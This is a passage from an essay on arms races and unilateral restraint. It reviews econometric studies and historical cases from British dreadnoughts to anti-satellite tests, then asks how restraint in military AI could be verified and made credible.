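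Inertia makes it even harder to tell whether rivals are responding to each other. The best predictor of a country's military spending is usually what it spent the year before, since soldiers stay on the payroll and warships take years to build. Two budgets can therefore rise together for decades without either affecting the other. Smith points out that the fatigue term could measure exhaustion, how quickly a country moves towards a level it has already chosen, or bureaucratic habit, and the equation would look the same in each case.

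Greece and Turkey, NATO members with a long-running dispute over Cyprus, show how a shared cause can make rivals' military spending look like an arms race. In *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000) studied each country's military spending as a share of national output from 1958 to 1997. They sorted the years into high and low spending, with averages of about 6.5 and 4.4 per cent for Greece and 5.3 and 3.9 per cent for Turkey. Both countries moved to high spending in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus, and stayed there until 1983, so those years viewed alone would look like an arms race.

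The other three decades look different. Turkey spent heavily from 1961 to 1967 while Greece did not, and Greece kept its spending high for five years after Turkey's came down in 1984. Smith and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that either country copied what the other had done the year before, but not the hypothesis that the two decided independently. Whether a country's spending was high or low, it had a chance of between 86 and 96 per cent of staying that way the following year, which fits bureaucratic and political inertia better than reaction. Still, forty annual observations cannot rule out a modest response, and classifying spending only as high or low hides small adjustments.

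Researchers have found the clearest reaction between India and Pakistan. According to Smith, their spending fitted a stable version of Richardson's equations from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Even the earlier pattern depends on the method used. Oren (1994), in *The Indo-Pakistani Arms Competition*, found that each country responded to high levels of arms on the other side with low levels of its own, the reverse of a race, as he had found for the two superpowers. He argues that states treat strength as evidence of intentions as well as capability. If a weak state and a strong one behave with equal hostility, the weak one looks more aggressive because it is risking conflict from a weaker position. On this theory, a state that cuts its arms but goes on behaving as before could alarm its rival. Bluth and Lee (2019),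 in *The conventional arms race between India and Pakistan*, disagree that the reaction is mutual, calling the contest a two-player game "with only one side in full force".

Pooling many countries gives researchers more data but requires them to assume that countries respond in roughly similar ways. In *Determining Military Expenditures*, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) used figures for 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. In their main results, hostile states' military spending had a small positive effect on a country's own spending, but they could not distinguish it statistically from zero. When they left out most members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, they found a clear effect from the combined spending of all the countries that affect a state's security, mostly its neighbours, whether hostile or not. One explanation they offer is that governments want the equipment their neighbours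 have even when they don't feel threatened by it. If that is right, restraint might influence other countries by making a weapon less fashionable, which is quite different from Richardson's idea.

Dunne and Smith (2007) surveyed the main methods in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and concluded that how strongly rivals react to each other is unlikely to stay constant over time. They also warned against studying two countries without considering the wider strategic setting. Smith's later chapter reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. He adds that researchers have so many measures, periods and control variables to choose from that they can keep searching until a result matches what they already believed. This is a reason to discount the positive findings.

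The negative findings also deserve less weight because most tests measure spending. A government can respond to a rival by changing what it buys without changing its total budget, and a test of total spending would miss this. Dunne and Smith suspect that the emphasis on quantity is misleading, and that contests over quality between unlike opponents, particularly governments and armed groups, may matter much more. The tests therefore show that rivals' spending rarely reacts strongly and steadily, but they provide much less evidence about whether one army copies another's software.

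### The argument over the Cold War

Statistical tests are ambiguous for the Cold War too, even though responses should be easy to find there because each superpower treated the other as its main adversary. Dunne and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the equations. The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, described each side as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes, although he thought the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed.

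In a speech on 18 September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara made the best-known case that rivals' weapons programmes respond to each other. The Soviet Union was deploying a defence against ballistic missiles, and he explained why the United States had been slow to do the same. He argued that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel the advantage. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech he endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China, and Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted" for that reason.

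Others developed this idea into a theory that American planners always overestimated future Soviet forces, added a margin for the worst case and built against the result. By the time the smaller Soviet force appeared, they had committed the country to higher spending. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this theory in two articles published in 1974. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, he objected that people who spoke of a race seldom made clear whether they were measuring budgets, launchers, warheads, total explosive power or missile accuracy, which need not change together. In the sequel, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, he denied that systematic overestimation had driven American programmes at all.

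His denial does not hold for the decade as a whole. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some American intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, at a time when the United States had about 2,200. It concludes that Washington seriously overestimated what the Soviet missile force could do. Such errors can feed a race, but they also mean that a state may be reacting to a programme its rival does not have, and real restraint by the rival would not necessarily correct the mistake.

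In January 1979, Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, gave Congress the strongest official case that Soviet weapons programmes responded little to American ones. He stated in the *DOD FY80 Annual Rpt* that Soviet developments had been "substantially insensitive" to the size of American and allied programmes for more than a decade. In the early 1970s, American defence budgets fell to 15 per cent below their level before the Vietnam War intensified, after adjusting for inflation, while Soviet spending kept rising by more than 3 per cent a year. Soviet deployments in Eastern Europe grew as American forces in Western Europe shrank in the late 1960s, and the two navies also moved in opposite directions. Brown saw no historical evidence that the Soviets would reciprocate restraint, except under specific and verifiable agreements.

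Two years later Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, used a shorter version of the remark to argue for a build-up. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his testimony records him quoting Brown: "When we build they build. When we stop they build."

Brown's longer statement is more careful than the slogan. He noted that Soviet defence spending had closely followed the growth of the Soviet economy, which suggests a domestic cause. He listed bureaucratic inertia and fear of NATO and China among the possible reasons, and estimated that as much as a quarter of Soviet ground and tactical air power was on the Chinese border. He said the American effort was larger than the Soviet one for some years under Nikita Khrushchev, and that much of the later Soviet investment must have gone into making up for those years.

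This last point weakens his case, because a state that is catching up will go on building after its rival cuts, as country B did when it started with 50 units. His case depends on how much the Soviets would have built if the United States had not cut, and Brown's comparison of trends can't show that. He was also asking Congress for a budget that would grow by about 3 per cent a year after inflation.

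McNamara and Brown could both have been right, because McNamara's prediction concerned a particular weapon and its countermeasure, while Brown's evidence was mostly about total spending. If the Americans had built a heavy missile defence, Soviet planners could have moved money into warheads without changing their overall budget. Brown does show that American cuts in the 1970s did not bring Soviet spending down, which is evidence against expecting a rival to match general budget restraint without an agreement. It is weaker evidence against restraint on a single weapon that a rival fears.

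The dispute has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, complains that opponents of nuclear modernisation still rely on the action-reaction story and that few people know the history well enough to contest it.

### Arming as a choice

Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models arming as a choice rather than an automatic response. In each period, two states decide whether to build another unit of arms, see what the other has done, and then decide whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many as the defender.

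If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. How much they build depends on m, the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's that an attacker needs to win. At a ratio of 3, each state builds one unit. At 1.5 each builds three, and at 1.1 each builds eleven. As the ratio approaches 1, the number grows without limit. Slow detection also leads states to build more, because each can add more arms before its rival responds.

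In this model, a rival's response to a cut depends on how many units remain. If two states have ten units each, and a state needs 1.5 times its rival's units to win, a cut to eight by one state produces no response from the other. The other state does not build, because even an eleventh unit would not let it win, and it does not disarm, because it would gain nothing by doing so. If the first state cuts to seven, its rival may build and attack, and at five it attacks at once. A researcher who had seen only the cut to eight would record no reaction and could draw the dangerous conclusion that deeper cuts are also safe.

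In Fearon's model, states know each other's aims, and the version with these numbers has a sharp line between victory and defeat, so the figures are only illustrative. But they give a reason why the strength of reaction varies, as Dunne and Smith found. A state's position in a military technology race may also matter. In Vally Koubi's 1999 model, a state's research effort depends on how far ahead or behind it is, so a rival that is nearly level might respond to restraint quite differently from one that is far ahead or behind.

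### China's response to AlphaGo and American strategy

Chinese AI policy is usually explained as a reaction to foreign developments. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to regain its military edge over China and Russia with AI, robotics and other new technology. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China's State Council issued a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

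The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Elsa Kania's study of Chinese military writings, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found that officers had followed the Third Offset closely and saw AlphaGo's victory as a sign that AI could handle the kind of strategic reasoning needed to command in war.

This is good evidence that American programmes drew the Chinese military's attention to AI, but weaker evidence that they caused the national plan. The State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" programme for modernising industry in July 2015, eight months before the match with Lee Sedol. The 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition, but it also describes AI as a source of economic growth and a help with an ageing population, and sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry. A government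 with those aims had reason to invest in AI regardless of what the Pentagon did.

AlphaGo was a civilian program, so DeepMind would still have won its matches, and Chinese officers would still have watched them, even if the Pentagon had never announced the Third Offset. To the extent that China was responding to AlphaGo, US military restraint would not have removed the cause.

The United States has also tried to slow China directly, through export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In May 2024 China set up a 344 billion yuan state fund for its chip industry, about as large as the two previous funds combined. The timing suggests that the controls strengthened an effort that was already under way, since the first of these funds dates from 2014.

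A partial reversal of the controls is better evidence about restraint. In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a less powerful AI chip. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it, citing security concerns. Less American pressure did not lead China to relax its drive for self-sufficiency, at least in the following months. But China had reason to expect that Washington might block the sales again, and allowing chip sales does not limit America's own weapons.

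As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a statistical test of whether Chinese and American military AI programmes respond to each other. There is hardly enough data for one. Smith and colleagues had forty years of figures for Greece and Turkey and still had to reduce them to two levels, high and low, whereas the best-known public estimate of Chinese military spending on AI dates from 2021. The forecast that China would go ahead whatever the United States did assumes that China's programme barely responds to the American one, and nobody has measured that response.

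## What did rivals do when a state gave up a weapon?

States have held back on earlier weapons, often without a binding promise from their rivals, and historians know a good deal about what the rivals did next. The main cases run from British battleships in 1906 to American anti-satellite missiles in 2022. In one of them, the hydrogen bomb, the United States considered restraint and rejected it, so the dispute is over what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had held back.

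### British battleships, 1906–09

In 1905 Britain's outgoing Conservative government left a plan to start building four capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships) every year. The Liberals then won a landslide, after many of them had campaigned for less spending on arms and more on social programmes. They started three ships in 1906-7, three in 1907-8 and two in 1908-9, according to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*.

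Britain accompanied the cuts with an offer, which Edmund Robertson of the Admiralty described to Parliament in the debate printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906). Britain would plan only two ships for 1907-8, and would add a third if its disarmament proposals failed at the coming peace conference in The Hague. It would start work on the ships late in the year as a sign of good faith.

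Britain gave up little safety by making these cuts. The first round, which also covered destroyers and submarines, saved about £2.5 million, and Robertson reported that the admirals considered the navy's strength "overwhelming". At the end of 1907, Britain had nine dreadnoughts finished or under construction, and Germany had four. But Britain had introduced the dreadnought in 1906, making every older battleship obsolete, including its own. It was sending a mixed message by reducing the number of ships while improving their quality. Tirpitz (1920), the admiral who directed Germany's build-up, complained in *England and the German Fleet* that the English had forced dreadnoughts on every navy in the world.

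Each side could count the other's planned ships, because Britain published its naval budget every year and Germany fixed its programme by law. Work inside the shipyards was harder to see. In May 1907 the MP Carlyon Bellairs complained that the Admiralty had no authentic information about the armaments of six large armoured ships that Germany had begun or was about to begin (Hansard, 1907).

Germany did not reciprocate. It refused to discuss disarmament at The Hague, and four days after Bellairs spoke, another MP asked whether Britain would now start its third ship (Hansard, 1907), which it did. In November 1907 the German government published a new navy law, which raised its building rate from three capital ships a year to four until 1911. The law's main provision was that Germany would replace its battleships and cruisers after 20 years. The previous limit for battleships was 25 years. *The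 Novelle of 1908* (Steinberg, 1971) quotes the law in full.

Judging by these dates, British restraint seems to have failed, but it probably did not cause the German increase either. The Admiralty proposed the cut to two ships some weeks after Germany published its law. The earlier cuts could have had some influence, since Tirpitz's office had not yet decided on a new law in the summer of 1907. Tirpitz instead attributes the law to the ageing fleet and to parties in the German parliament competing to champion the navy. His memoirs are self-serving, but Sondhaus also describes him as following a long-term plan. Tirpitz wanted 60 capital ships and asked for them in stages to avoid alarming Britain or his own parliament.

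One clear effect of the small British programme of 1908-9 was to leave Britain with less margin for surprises. Late in 1908 naval intelligence learned that Germany had promised the contracts for some of the next year's ships months ahead of schedule. The Admiralty calculated that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and possibly 21, against 18 for Britain. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey proposed that each country's naval attaché inspect the other's shipyards, but Germany refused because Tirpitz wanted to keep the size and quality of his latest designs secret. After a public panic, Britain ordered eight ships in a single year.

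Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of inventing the threat of faster German shipbuilding to get a larger budget. In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann uses private letters and internal papers to show that senior officials believed in the threat. Their information about two early contracts was correct, but they wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Late deliveries of armour plate and a cumbersome procurement system were slowing the German yards.

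The British build-up moved Tirpitz a little further than the cuts had. In January 1909 he was willing to accept four British ships for every three German ones, on terms that would have enlarged the German programme by three ships. By November he would accept 16 to 11 over five years, which meant giving up three ships. The two sides still reached no agreement, partly because the German chancellor also wanted a promise of British neutrality in a war. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, thinks the talks never had a chance, since neither side would accept a disadvantage. He also points out that successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign-policy elite wanted a deal, but that Tirpitz could veto it. British restraint might therefore have won support in Berlin without producing an agreement.

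Historians now disagree about how much of a race this was. Bönker reports that many specialists on the Royal Navy have come to see Germany as less central to British policy than traditional accounts do. If they are right, the case is weaker evidence about action and reaction in either direction.

### Delay out of self-interest

States sometimes hold back a weapon regardless of what their rivals do. For much of the 19th century, the British navy discouraged the submarine, although it was a leader in submarine research. *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, Rodriguez and Lepore, 2017) quotes a 1901 memorandum by Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of naval construction. Wilson recalled that around 1879 the navy had examined a good design, shown by experiment that it was practicable, and then given the inventor no further encouragement. He believed this policy had delayed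 the submarine by about 20 years.

The reasoning was that Britain had the largest surface fleet, and submarines were a cheap way to sink it. Such an invention helps its inventor only until others copy it, and then it helps the weaker navies more. Suppose a new weapon would benefit the leader by 10 points a year while no one else had it, and set the leader back 5 points a year once rivals did. If copying takes three years, then over ten years the leader gains 30 points and loses 35, so it should leave the weapon alone. If copying takes five years, the leader gains 50 and loses 25, so it should build the weapon. Anything that speeds up copying, including spying, strengthens the case for delay, but only as long as nobody else is about to invent the same thing.

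That last condition ended the British policy. Blanken, Rodriguez and Lepore argue that a leader should hold back when competition is weak and push ahead when it is intense. Britain made that switch in 1901, soon after Germany's first two navy laws, and by 1914 it had more submarines than Germany.

The policy's effect is uncertain. Wilson was judging his own work, and France had launched an experimental naval submarine in 1888 without British help. Blanken and his co-authors suggest that Britain faced cruder German submarines in 1914 because of the earlier delay, but this is a guess. They also concede that the approach suits AI badly, because the Victorian navy could largely control what the royal shipyards produced, whereas the most advanced AI work happens in companies that no defence ministry controls.

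### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then had to decide whether to develop a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". Its members expected such a bomb to obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949). Their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met under Robert Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the weapon and set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to link American renunciation to a pledge by other countries.

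The committee thought the military disadvantage would be bearable, because the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its stock of ordinary atomic bombs. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb feared what Stalin might do if he alone had it. The United States had detected the Soviet atomic test from radioactive debris in the air and could expect to detect a hydrogen bomb test the same way, but it had no way to see what went on in Soviet laboratories.

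President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a modern two-stage one in November 1955.

It is unclear whether the Soviets would have stopped work on the hydrogen bomb if the Americans had. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed", and that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. The physicist I. I. Rabi had wanted the United States to seek something close to a ban on thermonuclear tests, and to build the bomb only if that failed. According to a review of Bundy's book *Danger and Survival* in the same magazine, both the bomb's opponents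 and its champions ignored the idea.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that an American halt would not have stopped the Soviet program. Stalin and his security chief Beria already understood what the weapon could do, he argued, and would have gone ahead whether they took the halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was not in Stalin's confidence, so this is an informed guess, but the dates support it. His group had begun work in 1948, well before Truman's decision to develop the weapon, and Soviet spies had by then delivered early American ideas for it.

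Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, defended the committee in 1975 on grounds that Sakharov's account does not undermine. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct even if the Soviets had gone ahead, because the United States would have detected their first test and its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. Bundy's argument that restraint might have been mutual, by contrast, requires a Soviet leader who was willing to stop. Stalin was in power until his death in March 1953, and by then the Americans had already tested.

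### Pauses in nuclear testing

In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the West did the same. It had just completed a series of tests. The Americans and British were about to start theirs and went ahead. The Soviets resumed testing in the autumn. All three countries stopped in early November 1958, as negotiations opened in Geneva.

None of the nuclear powers gave up much at first when they paused testing, because each had hurried to finish its tests before the pause began. Explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but small ones underground could pass for earthquakes. The pause did not become a treaty, mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell the two apart. It had lasted almost three years when, on 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including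 the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet series began.

American officials believed that the Soviets had used the negotiations as cover for long preparations to resume testing. Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told the scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, and dismissed Sakharov's objection. This account doesn't establish how long others had been preparing. It is also unclear how firm a promise Khrushchev broke. President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and France, an American ally, had tested its first bomb in 1960.

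The 1963 attempt went much better. On 10 June Kennedy pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States gave up little, because it had completed a large atmospheric series the year before and could keep testing underground. Each side could also check on the other from outside its borders. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

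Kennedy's pledge probably helped bring about the test ban treaty, but other things also favoured one. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before the pledge, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and the West had offered much the same limited ban in 1962. France and China refused to sign. The signatories continued to conduct many underground tests, so the treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development.

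Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in August 1985 with a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests. He extended it several times, though the Soviet military disliked it, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, a kind of openness that earlier Soviet governments had refused. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. The Reagan administration said it needed the tests to keep its warheads reliable and to develop new ones. Gorbachev ended the halt in February 1987.

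Some scholars credit the halt with helping to bring about the American moratorium that Congress imposed in 1992. That claim is hard to assess because the Soviet Union no longer existed by then. The United States did not slow down while Gorbachev was holding back.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence. The United States then destroyed its stocks. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that further American work would show poorer states how to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The British navy had reasoned similarly about submarines.

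Outsiders could see parts of the American biological weapons program shut down, as when the army turned over laboratories at Fort Detrick to cancer research, but the Soviet Union could not confirm that secret work had ended. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and possessing such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American intelligence was suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin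 admitted the violation in 1992.

Historians disagree about the motive. Some Soviet officials said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. American deception about chemical and biological research may have encouraged that belief. Another explanation is that leading Soviet biologists, whose field had suffered badly under Stalin, persuaded the military of the value of genetic engineering to get money for their field. Either way, American restraint did not slow the Soviet programme, and the treaty helped to conceal it. It is less clear that stopping left the United States worse off, since matching the Soviet effort would not have protected anyone from anthrax.

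### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the US steps conditional on its agreement.

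NATO lost almost nothing by giving up its short-range nuclear weapons in Germany. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991, so NATO no longer needed them to stop an invasion, and they could hardly reach anything except Germany and its newly democratic neighbours. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could check much of what the other did. Satellites might show trucks and trains leaving a depot, but the two governments had no arrangement for counting warheads and never agreed on inspections.

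Gorbachev answered in eight days with a very similar list and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Both sides withdrew thousands of warheads, in one of the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's reply.

It is hard to say how much of this Bush caused. Soviet commanders had their own reasons to bring warheads home from republics that were breaking away, and might have moved many of them anyway. His announcement made it politically easier for Gorbachev to go further and faster. The lack of inspections mattered later, when American officials accused Russia of keeping some warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate, which Russia denies. Outside estimates usually put Russia's remaining tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

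### Anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor, it had not done so since, and it kept the interceptor. The pledge did not cover developing such weapons or testing them without hitting anything.

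Compliance is easy to check, since several countries track debris in orbit. By the end of 2023, more than 30 other states, most of them American allies, had made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These were the only other countries that had destroyed a satellite in such a test. Russia and China objected that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves, and promoted their own draft treaty against weapons in space.

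Neither Russia nor China is known to have carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test in the three years after the pledge. They may be quietly complying, but such tests are rare. Each country carried out only one between 2007 and 2021. At that rate, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in three years even without the pledge. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which would do far more damage than the missile tests.

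### What the matching cases have in common

| Restraint | Could the rival check? | Military value of what the state gave up | Did the rival also want to stop? | Treaty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British battleships, 1906–08 | Numbers yes, shipyards no | High per ship, but Britain had a wide lead | No | None | Germany built faster |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 (rejected) | Tests only | Disputed | Probably not under Stalin | None | Unknown |
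| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Mostly | Moderate | Yes, for a time | Talks failed | Matched after seven months, then broken |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low | Yes | Within eight weeks | Matched |
| Soviet tests, 1985–87 | Mostly | Moderate | No | None at the time | Not matched |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Low | No | 1972, without inspections | Matched in public, secretly expanded |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Hardly | Low | Yes | None | Largely matched |
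| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Low | Apparently not | UN resolution, not binding | Allies joined, rivals did not |

Leaving aside the hydrogen bomb, rivals matched restraint in three of seven cases, and in all three they had their own reasons to stop. No other feature fits the outcomes as well. Treaties followed restraint in both 1963 and 1972, but rivals reciprocated only in 1963, and they reciprocated the withdrawals of 1991 without a treaty. Germany could read Britain's shipbuilding plans in the newspaper and still built more ships. What was given up had little military value in 1963 and 1991, but the same was true of biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing.

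This finding is somewhat circular, because part of the evidence that Gorbachev wanted to stop in 1991 is that he did stop. Some of the evidence is independent, since the danger of losing warheads in a collapsing state was plain before Bush spoke. The Western offer of a limited test ban in 1962 is also partly independent evidence of a wish to stop. But if the rival already wanted to stop, restraint may only have given it an occasion to do so. In stag hunt terms, the first move raised each side's confidence in the other. It could not have had that effect on Tirpitz, who would have preferred a larger fleet whatever Britain did.

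Verification seems to matter less for getting a rival to agree than for what happens afterwards. Nobody could have hidden a return to atmospheric nuclear tests after 1963, but the Soviet Union hid an industrial-scale biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. A state that gives up a weapon it cannot monitor may get a promise in return and never learn whether its rival kept it.

Timing was also a problem in several cases. A state can most easily show restraint when it is ahead, as the models of races also suggest, but its rivals then have the most reason to distrust it. The Soviet Union offered to stop testing in 1958 just after finishing a series of tests, and the United States stopped destroying satellites once it had shown that it could. Britain proposed disarmament in 1906 when its navy was far ahead, and the conservative MP Arthur Lee told the Commons that foreigners suspected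 a world empire of trying to restrict "the legitimate growth of its rivals". Hatz reports that the Soviet Union similarly rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to cement American dominance.

Seven cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent, because five involve the same two countries. If matching were pure luck, a feature shared by three of the seven cases would have a 1 in 35 chance of fitting exactly the three in which the rival matched. Testing four such features raises the chance of finding a perfect fit to about 1 in 9. Historians also judge a rival's wishes with hindsight, which makes a misleading fit more likely.

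States also tend to give up the weapons they value least, which distorts the record in two directions. Rivals often place little value on the same weapons, so the successes make restraint look easier than it would be for a weapon both sides want. But giving up something nearly worthless reveals little about a state's intentions, so these cases may also understate how rivals would respond to a greater sacrifice. Gorbachev's test halt is the only case here in which a state clearly made a sacrifice for a long time while its rival carried on, and one case cannot show what such sacrifices generally achieve.

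Most military AI resembles the cases in which restraint failed. Hatz lists the differences from nuclear weapons that scholars raise most often, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations develop much of it, and that it changes fast and unpredictably. The first two make it resemble the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid in civilian institutes. Armies also expect a great deal from AI, as Tirpitz did from battleships, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much sign of wanting to give up military AI as a whole. Computer control over nuclear launches is closer to the tactical nuclear weapons of 1991, because it offers little that most governments want and exposes all of them to the same risk of an accident. A promise to keep people in charge of launches would be no easier to verify than the promises made in 1991, because it concerns software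 and procedures that satellites cannot see.

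## Has restraint in military AI been believed and matched?

Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States cut B-52 bombers into pieces and left the wreckage in the Arizona desert for three months so that Russian satellites could photograph it. A state that deletes a drone's autonomous attack mode can't show rivals it has done so in this way, because deleting software leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph.

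Restraint in software is also easy to reverse. Replacing a bomber takes years, but an army could restore deleted software with a single update. Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone who holds the model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up a working model) can undo this cheaply. A rival would therefore need to know that a model had the promised limits when inspectors saw it, that nobody had changed it since, and that there was no second model in an undeclared data centre.

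Verification, which means checking that a rival is keeping to a promised limit, can endanger the state being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this danger is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state isn't cheating, but what they see may help its enemies defeat it. If a state can't safely allow the access that would expose cheating, there will be no agreement, even when both sides would prefer one. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear inspections, because American intelligence used the UN teams to eavesdrop on his security services.

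Inspection procedures can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. No equivalent procedure has been proven for targeting software. To confirm that a drone cannot fire without approval, an inspector would probably have to study its code, and could learn which objects the software recognises and what fools it. Simple limits may be easier to inspect. Patell and Guest give the example of a weapon that disables itself when it crosses a border. It only has to detect its location, whereas a weapon that may fire only in self-defence has to determine whether an attack has begun.

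### What a promise has to cost

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in a narrower sense than giving up a capability. In their proposal, the United States would still build very powerful AI, but would convince its rivals that it would not use it to threaten their survival. Otherwise a rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack first. They distinguish four kinds of cost that could make such a promise believable:

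- **Tying hands:** the state pays only if it breaks its word. A president could publicly promise never to launch an AI-enabled first strike and support a law requiring Congress to approve one, so that breaking the promise would cause a crisis at home.
- **Sunk costs:** the state pays now, whatever it does later. The Pentagon could fund a large research programme to make military models obey a published rule against violating other countries' sovereignty.
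- **Instalment costs:** the state pays in the future, again whatever it does. The Pentagon could commit itself to paying auditors every year to check that the rule was still in place.
- **Reducible costs:** the state pays now and recovers the cost if it keeps its word. The United States could keep military AI chips in a third country and use them remotely, knowing that its host could destroy them if it attacked.

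A simple example shows why sunk costs fail in their model. Suppose the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. Peace is worth 0 and a preventive war −3. Dominating the rival is worth 10 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained United States would accept a sunk cost of up to 3 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 13 because it would also get to dominate its rival. The aggressive state will therefore match any cost the restrained one would accept, so the rival learns nothing from it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

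Tied hands and chips held abroad can work, because the state loses something only if it attacks. But the loss has to be at least 10, which is what an aggressive state gains by attacking. If the loss were 4, an aggressive state would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, attack, and still come out 6 ahead. A large enough loss makes an aggressive state behave like a restrained one, so the promise does not reveal the state's intentions.

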